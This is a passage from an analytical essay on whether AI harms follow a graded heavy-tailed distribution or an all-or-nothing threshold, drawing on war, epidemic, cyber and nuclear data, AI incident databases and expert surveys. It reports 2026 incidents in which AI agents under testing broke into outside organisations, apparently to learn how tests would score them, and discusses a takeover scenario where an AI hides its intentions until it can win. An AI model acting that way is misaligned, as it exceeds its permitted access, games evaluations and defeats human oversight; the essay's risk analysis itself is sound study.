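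This is the power law in Distribution B. With a cap at 8 billion, the whole distribution is the same, including the 0.5% chance of extinction. c doesn't need an unusual distribution to produce this tail. Sornette's *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* shows that if a quantity has a roughly constant density near zero, dividing by a power of it produces a power-law tail. However, the largest losses now come from the values of c closest to the threshold, so the inequality in Perrier's theorem points the wrong way. The chance of a large loss goes to zero instead of approaching the chance of crossing the threshold. It would also be strange for an AI system that had barely crossed the threshold to do the most damage.

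In Perrier's worked example, damage instead grows as c moves further past the threshold. The example uses a *fold*, a standard formula for a system that loses its stable state, in which x is proportional to the square root of c − c\*. A larger loss requires a larger offset, so η(y) doesn't shrink to zero. The state also grows gradually from zero, without the jump that the model assumes. The damage can still have a power-law tail, but only if c has one too. If c has a tail exponent of β and damage grows as (c − c\*)^k, the tail exponent of the damage is β/k. For example, it is 0.5 when β = 2 and k = 4.

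Perrier presents no data and doesn't specify what the control parameter is. The model has only one control parameter and leaves out people who notice a problem and respond. The practical proposal is to find such parameters, monitor them and keep them well away from their critical values. This would be sensible in all three cases above, but even if we knew the chance of crossing a critical value, we wouldn't know how much damage to expect.

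Experiments on small AI models provide some evidence about thresholds, although they measure skill rather than harm. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of models that differed only in size and random starting conditions, then tested them on adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could do it and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

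Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a small language model. They reset its last layers at random and retrained it, 80 times in all. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions scored close to 0% on a test of these questions, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The split remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. Average performance can therefore improve smoothly even though each model either has a skill or lacks it. In the same way, a smooth rise in average harm from AI would not show that individual outcomes fall along a continuum.

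### Sharp thresholds with graded consequences

Many physical systems have a sharp threshold and no typical size of event beyond it. *Self-Organized Criticality* (2020) describes the physicist Per Bak's example of a sandpile. Sand poured slowly onto a flat surface forms a pile that steepens until its slope reaches a critical value. More sand then sets off avalanches whose sizes follow a power law. Earthquakes show a similar pattern as stress builds up in the earth's crust, and a record from New Mexico fits a power law over six orders of magnitude.

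Laboratory materials under stress also slip by amounts that follow a power law. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reports a density exponent of 1.5, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5. The largest expected slip grows as (F − f)^−2, where f is the stress and F is its critical value, so halving the distance to the critical stress makes the largest expected slip four times as big. As the stress approaches this threshold, the range of possible slip sizes extends, but intermediate sizes still occur.

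If q is the chance of crossing a threshold, and G(x) is the chance that harm exceeds x once that has happened, then:

P(X > x) = q × G(x)

If every crossing causes the same amount of harm, G stays at 1 up to that amount, so the distribution is all-or-nothing. A power-law G makes the distribution graded, however sharp the threshold is.

A hypothetical AI disaster shows how such a G could arise. An engineered disease has a 45% chance of escaping and killing 1 million people in its first week. Each week after that, people have a 68% chance of stopping it, and if they fail, the total death toll grows tenfold. The chance of at least 10 million deaths is then about 14%, and of at least 100 million about 4.5%, as in Distribution B. The tail exponent depends on the chance of stopping the disease before the death toll grows tenfold. If that chance is 90%, the exponent is 1, and at 90% or below, the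 mean toll would be infinite without a cap.

The same disease can produce a gap in the distribution of deaths if people lose the ability to contain it. Suppose hospitals and governments stop functioning once 100 million people have died, so nobody can stop the disease after that. Every disaster that reaches 100 million deaths then kills everyone, and the chance of extinction rises from about 0.5% to 4.5%. Researchers use the term *dragon kings* for disasters much larger than the pattern of smaller ones would predict.

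Inferring a mechanism from the shape of a distribution is therefore risky. *Self-organised* systems, such as the sandpile, reach their critical point without anyone adjusting them and produce power laws, but *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* lists many other mechanisms that do too. Sornette discusses a claim that hospital waiting lists must regulate themselves because relative changes in their length follow a power law. Simulated lists that changed at random gave the same result, because relative changes become very large when a list is nearly empty.

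### What still separates the shapes

Distribution B gives a 44.5% chance of more than 1 million deaths without extinction, while Distribution A gives no chance of this. That difference remains however the harm arises and whatever scale a graph uses. How the curve ends greatly affects the risk of extinction, but it changes the probability of this middle range much less.

The other difference is in what causes the disasters, which the distribution doesn't show. In the disease example, every disaster that kills everyone first kills 1 million people, then 10 million. If people raised their weekly chance of stopping the disease from 68% to 90%, the chance of extinction would fall from 0.5% to roughly 0.005%. But the same probabilities could come from unrelated causes. Accidents and misuse might account for all the smaller disasters, while extinction could come only from a takeover by an AI system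 that hid its intentions until it could win. Better control of diseases would then save many lives but leave the chance of extinction at 0.5%.

Hanson notes that large wars and plagues often start as small ones, so preventing the small ones may be the best protection against the large. But he also gives cases where protecting against small disasters increases the risk from large ones. The usual advice for a small fire in a large building is to stay put, but doing so was fatal for many people in the World Trade Center. Letting more countries have nuclear weapons might discourage small wars but make large ones more likely.

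## What do past disasters and AI incidents show about the shape?

There is no long record of harm from advanced AI, but researchers have measured the harm from wars, epidemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, which AI might cause or resemble. Nuclear accidents are a relevant comparison because the worst ones happen when operators lose control of a powerful machine. Large events of all four kinds come close to a power law with a tail exponent below 1, so the distribution of harm is continuous and extremely heavy-tailed. The clearest exception is a gap in the record of radiation releases. Most of the harms in the much shorter record of AI incidents are small.

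### Fitted tails

The main sources on wars are *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) and *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). Clauset counts battle deaths in wars between states, while Cirillo and Taleb also include civil wars, the mass killings of some dictatorships, and civilian deaths where historians give them. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, also by Cirillo and Taleb, applies their method to epidemics.

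Studies of cyber risk often compare very different attacks by counting the personal records stolen, such as credit card numbers. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) did this for the early 2000s, and *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) repeated it with more data. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear power accidents since 1946 and measures the damage in dollars, counting each death as $6 million.

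| Events | Data | Power law starts at | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 95 wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 |
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | 565 conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 |
| Epidemics (*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*) | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 |
| Data breaches (Maillart and Sornette) | 956 breaches, 2000–2008 | 70,000 records | 0.7 |
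| Data breaches (Wheatley and colleagues) | 619 large breaches, 2007–2015 | 50,000 records | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
| Nuclear accidents (Wheatley and colleagues) | 59 accidents after 1980 | $20 million | 0.55 |

The sources report tail heaviness in different ways, so their figures must be converted to the tail exponent, α, before they can be compared. Clauset gives a density exponent of 1.53, which is α + 1, so α is 0.53. Cirillo and Taleb give ξ (xi), which is 1/α, so their values of 1.50 for conflicts and 1.62 for epidemics become 0.67 and 0.62. The other figures are already tail exponents.

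With α at 0.53, a war that has caused 100,000 battle deaths has about a 30% chance of reaching 1 million. Clauset tested the fit in a 2019 chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by simulating many sets of wars from the fitted power law. Of these sets, 78% matched the curve less well than the real wars did. A new war has begun every 1.91 years on average. Combining that rate with the power law gives a 43% chance that at least one war in a given century will cause as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million.

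The older figures are rough. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China centre on 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb say the true number could be ten times smaller. To see how much this matters, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts from their data, and repeated this 100,000 times. α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of these trials. The epidemic estimate is weaker because only 25 epidemics exceed the starting size. Its range within one standard error is about 0.47 to 0.91.

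### When a bounded toll seems to have an infinite mean

An uncapped power law with any of these exponents has an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb check for this by dividing the largest event so far by the sum of all events so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the record grows, because no single event can keep dominating the total. For epidemics, the ratio didn't shrink. The world population caps every toll, so Cirillo and Taleb call these tolls only *apparently* infinite-mean.

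They solve this with the logarithmic transformation described in the previous section, which stretches the scale near the cap. With a cap of 8 billion, a toll of 100 million becomes 100.6 million, 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, and 7.2 billion becomes 18.4 billion. They fit a curve to the stretched tolls and use it to calculate the mean number of deaths, which they call the *shadow mean* because it isn't visible in the record alone.

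When each conflict's toll is scaled up to today's population, conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths have a recorded average of 17.7 million and a shadow mean of 36.9 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the recorded average is 13.9 million and the shadow mean is 20.1 million. The exact cap matters little, since raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for conflicts only to 40.4 million.

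The shape of the curve just below the cap matters far more, as Corral's comparison of capped curves for epidemics showed. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, yet about half of the shadow mean for conflicts comes from wars that would kill a larger share. The method gives a sensible finite answer if the power law continues into this range, but Cirillo and Taleb have no observations there that could confirm that it does.

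### Power law or log-normal?

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. Under a log-normal, the logarithm of the death toll follows a normal curve. The tail is still heavy, but the mean is finite even without a cap on deaths, and the larger an epidemic already is, the less likely it is to grow another tenfold.

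Corral found that a power law adequately fits the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but that a log-normal fits significantly better once smaller epidemics are included. The fitted power-law exponent is 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rises as the minimum size is raised, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal. Corral also simulated 72 death tolls from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and the ratio of the largest toll to the sum behaved much as it does for the real epidemics. That ratio is therefore poor evidence of an infinite mean in a record this short.

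The two curves differ less than the dispute suggests, and neither has a gap in the middle. Under Corral's log-normal, an epidemic that has killed 1 million people has about a 33% chance of reaching 10 million deaths. The chance of going from 10 million to 100 million is 23%, and from 100 million to 1 billion it is 16%. A power law with α = 0.62 gives 24% at every step. Overall, an epidemic that has killed 1 million people has a 1.2% chance of killing 1 billion under the log-normal and a 1.4% chance under the power law.

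*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that, for hacking breaches since 2014, a log-normal is statistically indistinguishable from a power law that stops at a maximum size. For financial losses, *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 5% exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. These figures correspond to an α of about 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million and about 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion, so the tail becomes steeper, as a log-normal tail would. The mean loss is still around 160 times the median.

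Breach data also show that a cap estimated from past events can be far too low. In 2015, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. By 2019, some breaches had exceeded 1 billion records.

### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette named dragon kings, the outsized disasters mentioned in the previous section. *Dragon-kings* (2012) sets out his hypothesis that such events come from amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in smaller ones. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (Sornette, 2026) extends the idea to sudden collapses of political legitimacy and cascades of violence. *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (2023) describes a model in which self-amplification produces dragon kings in a system whose smaller events follow a power law. A tail fitted to the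 smaller events can't predict dragon kings, because those events contain little information about the mechanism that produces them.

Among the four kinds of disaster, nuclear accidents are the best example of a bimodal pattern. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette use a magnitude scale on which each additional point means ten times as much radiation released. Of the fifteen accidents that score above 3.5, eleven score below about 5 and fit a power law. The other four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym accident in the Soviet Union) score between 7 and 8. No accident scores between 5 and 7, a hundredfold range in radiation released. Under the power law fitted to the smaller releases, only about one of the fifteen would score above 7. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, cascading failures make an accident uncontrollable.

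Wheatley and colleagues compared a single curve with a combination of a curve and a separate cluster, and the combination fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). The evidence is only moderate because there were just fifteen accidents, and they chose the test after seeing how tightly the four points clustered.

Nuclear accidents look bimodal when measured by radiation, but the gap is much less clear in financial damage, which looks more or less continuous. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym did far less financial damage than their magnitudes would suggest. For the three costliest accidents after 1980, the test for dragon kings gives p-values of around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues modelled the largest losses with a somewhat heavier power law, with α at 0.4. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly that the largest nuclear accidents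 are dragon kings, partly because the two measures are related, but reports that its tests lose power when they include the top 20 accidents.

The takeover argument predicts a separate cluster of AI harms at the top of the distribution, and the radiation record shows that an engineered system can produce something similar. But smaller releases were also common, and operators had chances to learn from them. Wars offer no comparable evidence, since a single power law accounts for both the Second World War and much smaller wars. No historical record could include human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Past disasters are useful evidence about the middle of the distribution, but we can't use them to determine whether there is a second peak at the very top.

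### Recorded harm from AI

AI incident databases rely mainly on public reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD's monitor uses a slightly different definition and separately lists *hazards* that could plausibly have led to harm. Counts from these databases therefore mix serious injuries with events in which nobody was hurt.

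Some databases rate severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, of which 567 involve malicious actors and 314 involve failures or limitations of AI systems. The tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy. These ratings are ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unknown amount. Nobody can calculate a tail exponent from them, because that requires sizes in deaths or money.

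*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that 96% of incidents involving self-driving cars and similar vehicles between 2014 and 2025 were negligible or minor, and only three were substantial. Severity may be rising, but the trend is weak (p = 0.078). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to AI use, while the largest losses from a single incident are growing. In 2022, a typical incident was an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy, whereas by 2026 a growing number of families were suing over deaths. The paper forecasts, without fitting a distribution to past losses, that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the largest risks.

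Two other projects have fitted curves to AI data, but to different quantities. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents and found that the number of reports per incident approximately follows a power law. Report counts measure attention, and a strange but harmless failure can attract more of it than a costly fraud. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of wrong answers from 21 language models on a scale with eight levels above zero. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model, and a scale with a fixed maximum can't show how a tail behaves at very large sizes. Nobody appears to have published a tail exponent for the deaths or financial losses that AI incidents cause.

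The most striking AI incidents of 2026 were intrusions by agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, and Anadolu Agency reported that 15 systems were affected in one case. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. None of the intrusions is known to have killed or injured anyone. The main known consequences were for the developers. For example, Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

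### From small harms to large ones

A power law links the number of small events to the number of large ones, so a record of small harms can in principle be used to test a claim about catastrophes. If AI causes on average one event per century with more than 1 million deaths, and death tolls follow a power law with α = 0.5 down to ten deaths, there should be about 32 events per century with more than 1,000 deaths (1,000^0.5) and about 316 with more than ten (100,000^0.5).

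| α | Events above 1,000 deaths per century | Events above 10 deaths per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 13 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 316 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 3,162 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A lighter tail implies more small events for every large one, so a quiet record counts more strongly against it.

With α = 0.5, about 13 AI events with more than ten deaths each should have occurred in the roughly four years since chatbots came into wide use. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is about three in a million. For events with more than 1,000 deaths, the expected number is only 1.3, and the chance of seeing none is 28%. The absence of thousand-death disasters is therefore weak evidence, while the scarcity of smaller ones is strong evidence against this combination of assumptions.

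How rare these events are depends partly on what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database lists the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after automated flight software responded to faulty sensors, but that software had little in common with a language model. Armed forces have also used AI to help choose targets, and it is hard to know how many of the resulting deaths would have happened anyway. Excluding such cases, the public record contains far fewer than a dozen AI accidents or attacks on this scale since late 2022.

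One possible explanation is that the power law doesn't reach down to ten deaths. Clauset's power law for wars starts at 7,061 battle deaths. Extending it down to 1,000 would predict about 144 wars in his data, but there are only 95. Corral's log-normal for epidemics implies about five epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths for every one with more than 1 million, whereas a power law with α = 0.62 implies 72. Historians have surely missed many small epidemics, which would account for some of this difference. The largest war in Clauset's data is about 2,400 times as deadly as the smallest one his power law covers, while going from ten deaths to 1 million means extrapolating over a factor of 100,000.

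Conversely, if there had been no AI events with more than ten deaths in four years, a standard 95% upper limit on their rate would be about 0.75 a year. This would limit million-death events to about one every 95 years with α = 0.37, one every 420 years with α = 0.5, and one every 4,200 years with α = 0.7. These exponents all appear in the table of fitted tails, yet the limits they give differ by a factor of more than 40. That range does not include the uncertainty about whether the power law applies at all.

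### Why a quiet record may mislead

The first doubt is whether harms are reported evenly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research that uses incident databases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, finds that some uncertainty about the extent of harm is unavoidable. Harm spread over many people is easier to miss than an accident that kills ten people at once, which would make the news in most countries. If faulty medical software slightly raised the death rate among thousands of patients, it might take years for anyone to connect the deaths.

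Missing reports also affect the fitted shape. Small events are the easiest to miss, which makes large ones seem a bigger share of the total. Wheatley and colleagues got a lower exponent for nuclear accidents when they included those below $20 million, where they thought reporting was incomplete. Almost 40% of the breaches in the later cyber study had no known size. Today's AI databases probably have both problems, and a tail fitted to them would look heavier than it is if the missing incidents were mostly small.

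AI systems are also changing quickly, so incidents from a few years ago involve much weaker systems than those in use now. How much this affects the distribution of harm is hard to predict. For data breaches, α fell from 0.57 to 0.37 in eight years, which means that very large breaches became a bigger share of the total. The sizes and timing of wars, by contrast, are consistent with a single unchanging process from 1823 to 2003, despite enormous changes in weapons and populations. A real change would also be hard to detect. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years before it was statistically distinguishable from chance.

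Nuclear power shows that medium-sized accidents can become less common without large ones doing so. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators introduced better training and emergency procedures. The median damage from accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Fuller reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. Wheatley and colleagues also suggest that better controls may prevent moderate accidents but lead to rarer, larger ones. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a falling number of incidents would be poor evidence about the worst outcomes.

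The most important objection to inferring the shape from past incidents comes from the takeover argument. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could take over, we could learn almost nothing about the chance of a takeover from the number of small accidents. This makes the argument hard to test, because a quiet record is consistent with both a dangerous system that is waiting and the absence of one.

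The 2026 intrusions bear on this claim because the systems involved broke rules openly enough for people to discover it, while they were far too weak to take over anything. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that dangerous systems stay hidden until they can win or that they make visible attempts first. If intrusions like these had a 30% chance of happening under the first view and a 90% chance under the second, the probability of the first view would fall from 50% to 25%.

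Someone who holds the first view can reply that it never applied to systems like these. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, a narrow, short-term aim. A system with long-term plans would have more reason to avoid getting caught, and any that avoided it would be missing from the list of disclosed incidents. If so, the intrusions were likely under both views, perhaps 80% under the first and 90% under the second, and the probability of the first view falls only from 50% to 47%.

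The intrusions are good evidence that some AI systems will exceed their limits before they are powerful enough to resist correction, but much weaker evidence that every dangerous system will. They are also of little use for estimating how many people such failures might kill, because a breach that kills no one counts as zero on that scale, however many agents took part.

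## What shape do expert estimates imply?

Experts can estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened, including those that would leave nobody to record them, but their estimates are opinions and can't replace measurements. The main surveys offer a few broad levels of severity, or ask about one or two thresholds, rather than asking for a whole distribution of deaths. Readers therefore have to infer the shape from a handful of points.

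### A hundred points over five levels

The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026). It reports a *Delphi study*, in which a panel answers anonymously, sees the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise. The researchers questioned 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

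| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

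On average, experts rated "dangerous capabilities" the risk most likely to cause catastrophic harm. This category covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help develop weapons or spread copies of themselves. Their average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from this risk (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if companies and governments took no new measures. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, concentration of power at 18.0%, misalignment at about 17% and competition between developers at 16.6%.

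The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the panel did not estimate a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. Many of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks.

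Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave substantial probability to the middle levels as well as the top one. They take this to mean that the experts were unsure how large the harm would be, rather than whether it would happen. The published averages support them. Dangerous capabilities have a mean severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the 21.5 points out of 100 for catastrophe were the only ones above "negligible", the mean would be 1.86. A mean of 3.49 requires at least 42 points on "substantial" and "severe" combined. That minimum assumes about 42 points on "severe", 36 on "minor" and none on "substantial" or "negligible".

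The averages also suggest that views on misalignment are more spread out than those on some other risks. Misalignment has a larger catastrophic share than false information (12.8%) but, unlike false information, is not among the five risks with the highest mean severity, so its remaining points must be lower on the scale. An AI-written summary of the experts' comments, which the panel saw in the third round, described a split between those who thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and those who found it implausible with current systems. But one expert expected that even misalignment short of a catastrophe could cost billions, spread over many AI agents.

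### What the levels hide

These results count against the view that AI will do either negligible or catastrophic harm by 2030. They provide much less evidence about the dispute over extinction, because the top level in the Delphi study has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 2 million people gets the same rating as one that kills 8 billion. Distributions A and B, the hypothetical all-or-nothing and graded cases, differ mainly in how likely they make disasters between these two sizes, which the study groups together.

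A catastrophe in the study also needn't kill anyone. Experts considered ten kinds of harm and, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, were told to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. A total surveillance state therefore counts as catastrophic, and so does a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

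On the financial scale, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither. The original threshold for catastrophe was $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a pilot test because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. They left the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion could matter a great deal if losses are heavy-tailed. Under a power law with α = 0.5, losses in the gap are about 2.2 times as likely as losses above $100 billion. If experts counted all losses in the gap as catastrophic, the probability of catastrophic losses would be more than three times what it should be. If they counted them as severe, the catastrophic probability would be right but the severe probability would be too high. A peak at either level could therefore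 be an artifact of the answer categories.

Some experts may also have added up many small losses. One who rated discrimination by AI doubted that modest measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years without a single disaster. Adding up losses is a reasonable way to answer a question about harm over five years, but it means that an expert who gave a catastrophic rating didn't necessarily expect a catastrophic event.

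The panel then repeated the exercise assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The catastrophic share for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the share for every risk stayed at 5% or more. This partial reduction is consistent with both graded harm and a threshold, because safety measures could make disasters smaller or make crossing the threshold less likely.

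### How bad is "extremely bad"?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In one question, respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then give a probability for each of five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from the first survey as 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

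These five medians add up to only 80%, so together they don't describe any respondent's view of the future. Each respondent's five answers should add up to 100%, and so should the averages, but the median of each answer can come from a different person. Read as a distribution, the medians have one peak, on the good side, and decline steadily towards the worst outcome.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, the largest of the series so far with 2,778 respondents. It found that 68% still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

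"Extremely bad" is a value judgement, so we can't convert it into a number of deaths or dollars. Extinction is only an example, and one respondent might include a permanent dictatorship while another might not. The question also covers benefits. Someone who expected an AI-assisted pandemic to kill 100 million people, followed by centuries of prosperity, could reasonably call the long-run effect "on balance good". The five outcomes therefore describe the value of the long-run future more than the harm from disasters.

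Another AI Impacts question asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is more precise, but it groups a future in which everyone dies with one in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of such a question. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. AI Impacts presents this agreement as a sign that the result is robust, which is fair if the aim is to learn how worried researchers are. But the agreement is ambiguous about the shape of harm. Researchers may see few extremely bad outcomes apart from extinction and disempowerment, which would suggest a cluster at the top. Or they may have a general sense that the risk is about 5% and give that answer to any question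 about something terrible.

The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment and a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. About a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the relevant conferences. The answers also predate the AI intrusions of 2026.

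The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Neither figure measures the chance of smaller disasters, so the rise shows more concern about the worst outcomes but not whether the distribution has become more bimodal.

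### Tail exponents from a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about two sizes of disaster, both measured by loss of life. It defined a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years, and *extinction* as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants included specialists in particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

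Because the second disaster is about ten times as large as the first, the ratio rule gives a tail exponent directly:

α = log₁₀ (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of extinction)

The table uses the medians usually quoted from the tournament's 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues, for disasters by 2100.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes | Implied α |
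|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 1.16 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 1.73 |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by a factor of nearly eight, but their estimates of how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction differ much less. Both groups think an AI catastrophe is far more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. This makes sense if survivors of a nuclear war could hold out far from the targets, while a hostile AI system could keep looking for them. Carlsmith put the probability of a similar step, from trillion-dollar damage to the disempowerment of humanity, at 40%.

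An α of 0.60 is also close to the exponents for past wars and epidemics. This could suggest that the experts see AI as one more source of heavy-tailed disasters, but only if the same power law holds for smaller disasters. If it does, someone who accepts both medians should expect about seven AI disasters that kill at least 1 million people by 2100 (0.12 × 800^0.6). Someone who accepted both medians but expected only one such disaster would need an average α of about 0.32 between 1 million and 800 million deaths. This is lower than any of the exponents fitted to past disasters, so that person would expect unusually few mid-sized disasters relative to larger ones.

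For nuclear war, the same extension gives absurd results. The experts' exponent would imply about 190 nuclear wars with more than 1 million deaths by 2100, and the superforecasters' would imply more than 4,000. An exponent calculated from two points describes only the range between them, and the curve must be much flatter below 800 million deaths than above it. Perhaps the forecasters think a nuclear war that kills a million people would probably go on to kill hundreds of millions, but would very rarely kill everyone.

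The exponent also depends on how the curve ends. The calculation treats extinction as a disaster ten times as large as a catastrophe, which is right if any disaster strong enough to kill 8 billion people leaves no survivors. Hanson's soft cutoff assumes that some people are much harder to kill than others, so leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors takes a disaster about 14 million times as strong as one that kills 800 million. The experts' medians for AI then imply an α of only 0.08, which means that the probability of exceeding a given strength barely falls as that strength increases. Anyone who accepts both the soft cutoff and the medians must think that something specific to AI, such as deliberate killing, accounts for most of the extinction risk.

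The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups have had reason to change their minds since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. Superforecasters therefore do not always expect slower progress than experts. A Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr in September 2026, describes a question that the institute asked in late spring about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This is nearly the same threshold as in the tournament, so the answers can show whether concern has grown. However, one threshold gives only one point on the exceedance curve, which is not enough to estimate an exponent.

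### Why two thresholds are not enough

Even accurate, up-to-date answers about two thresholds aren't enough to distinguish a heavy tail from a second peak. Suppose there is a 12% chance of more than 800 million deaths from AI and a 3% chance of extinction. The remaining 9% belongs to disasters between these sizes, but the two answers don't determine how it is distributed among them.

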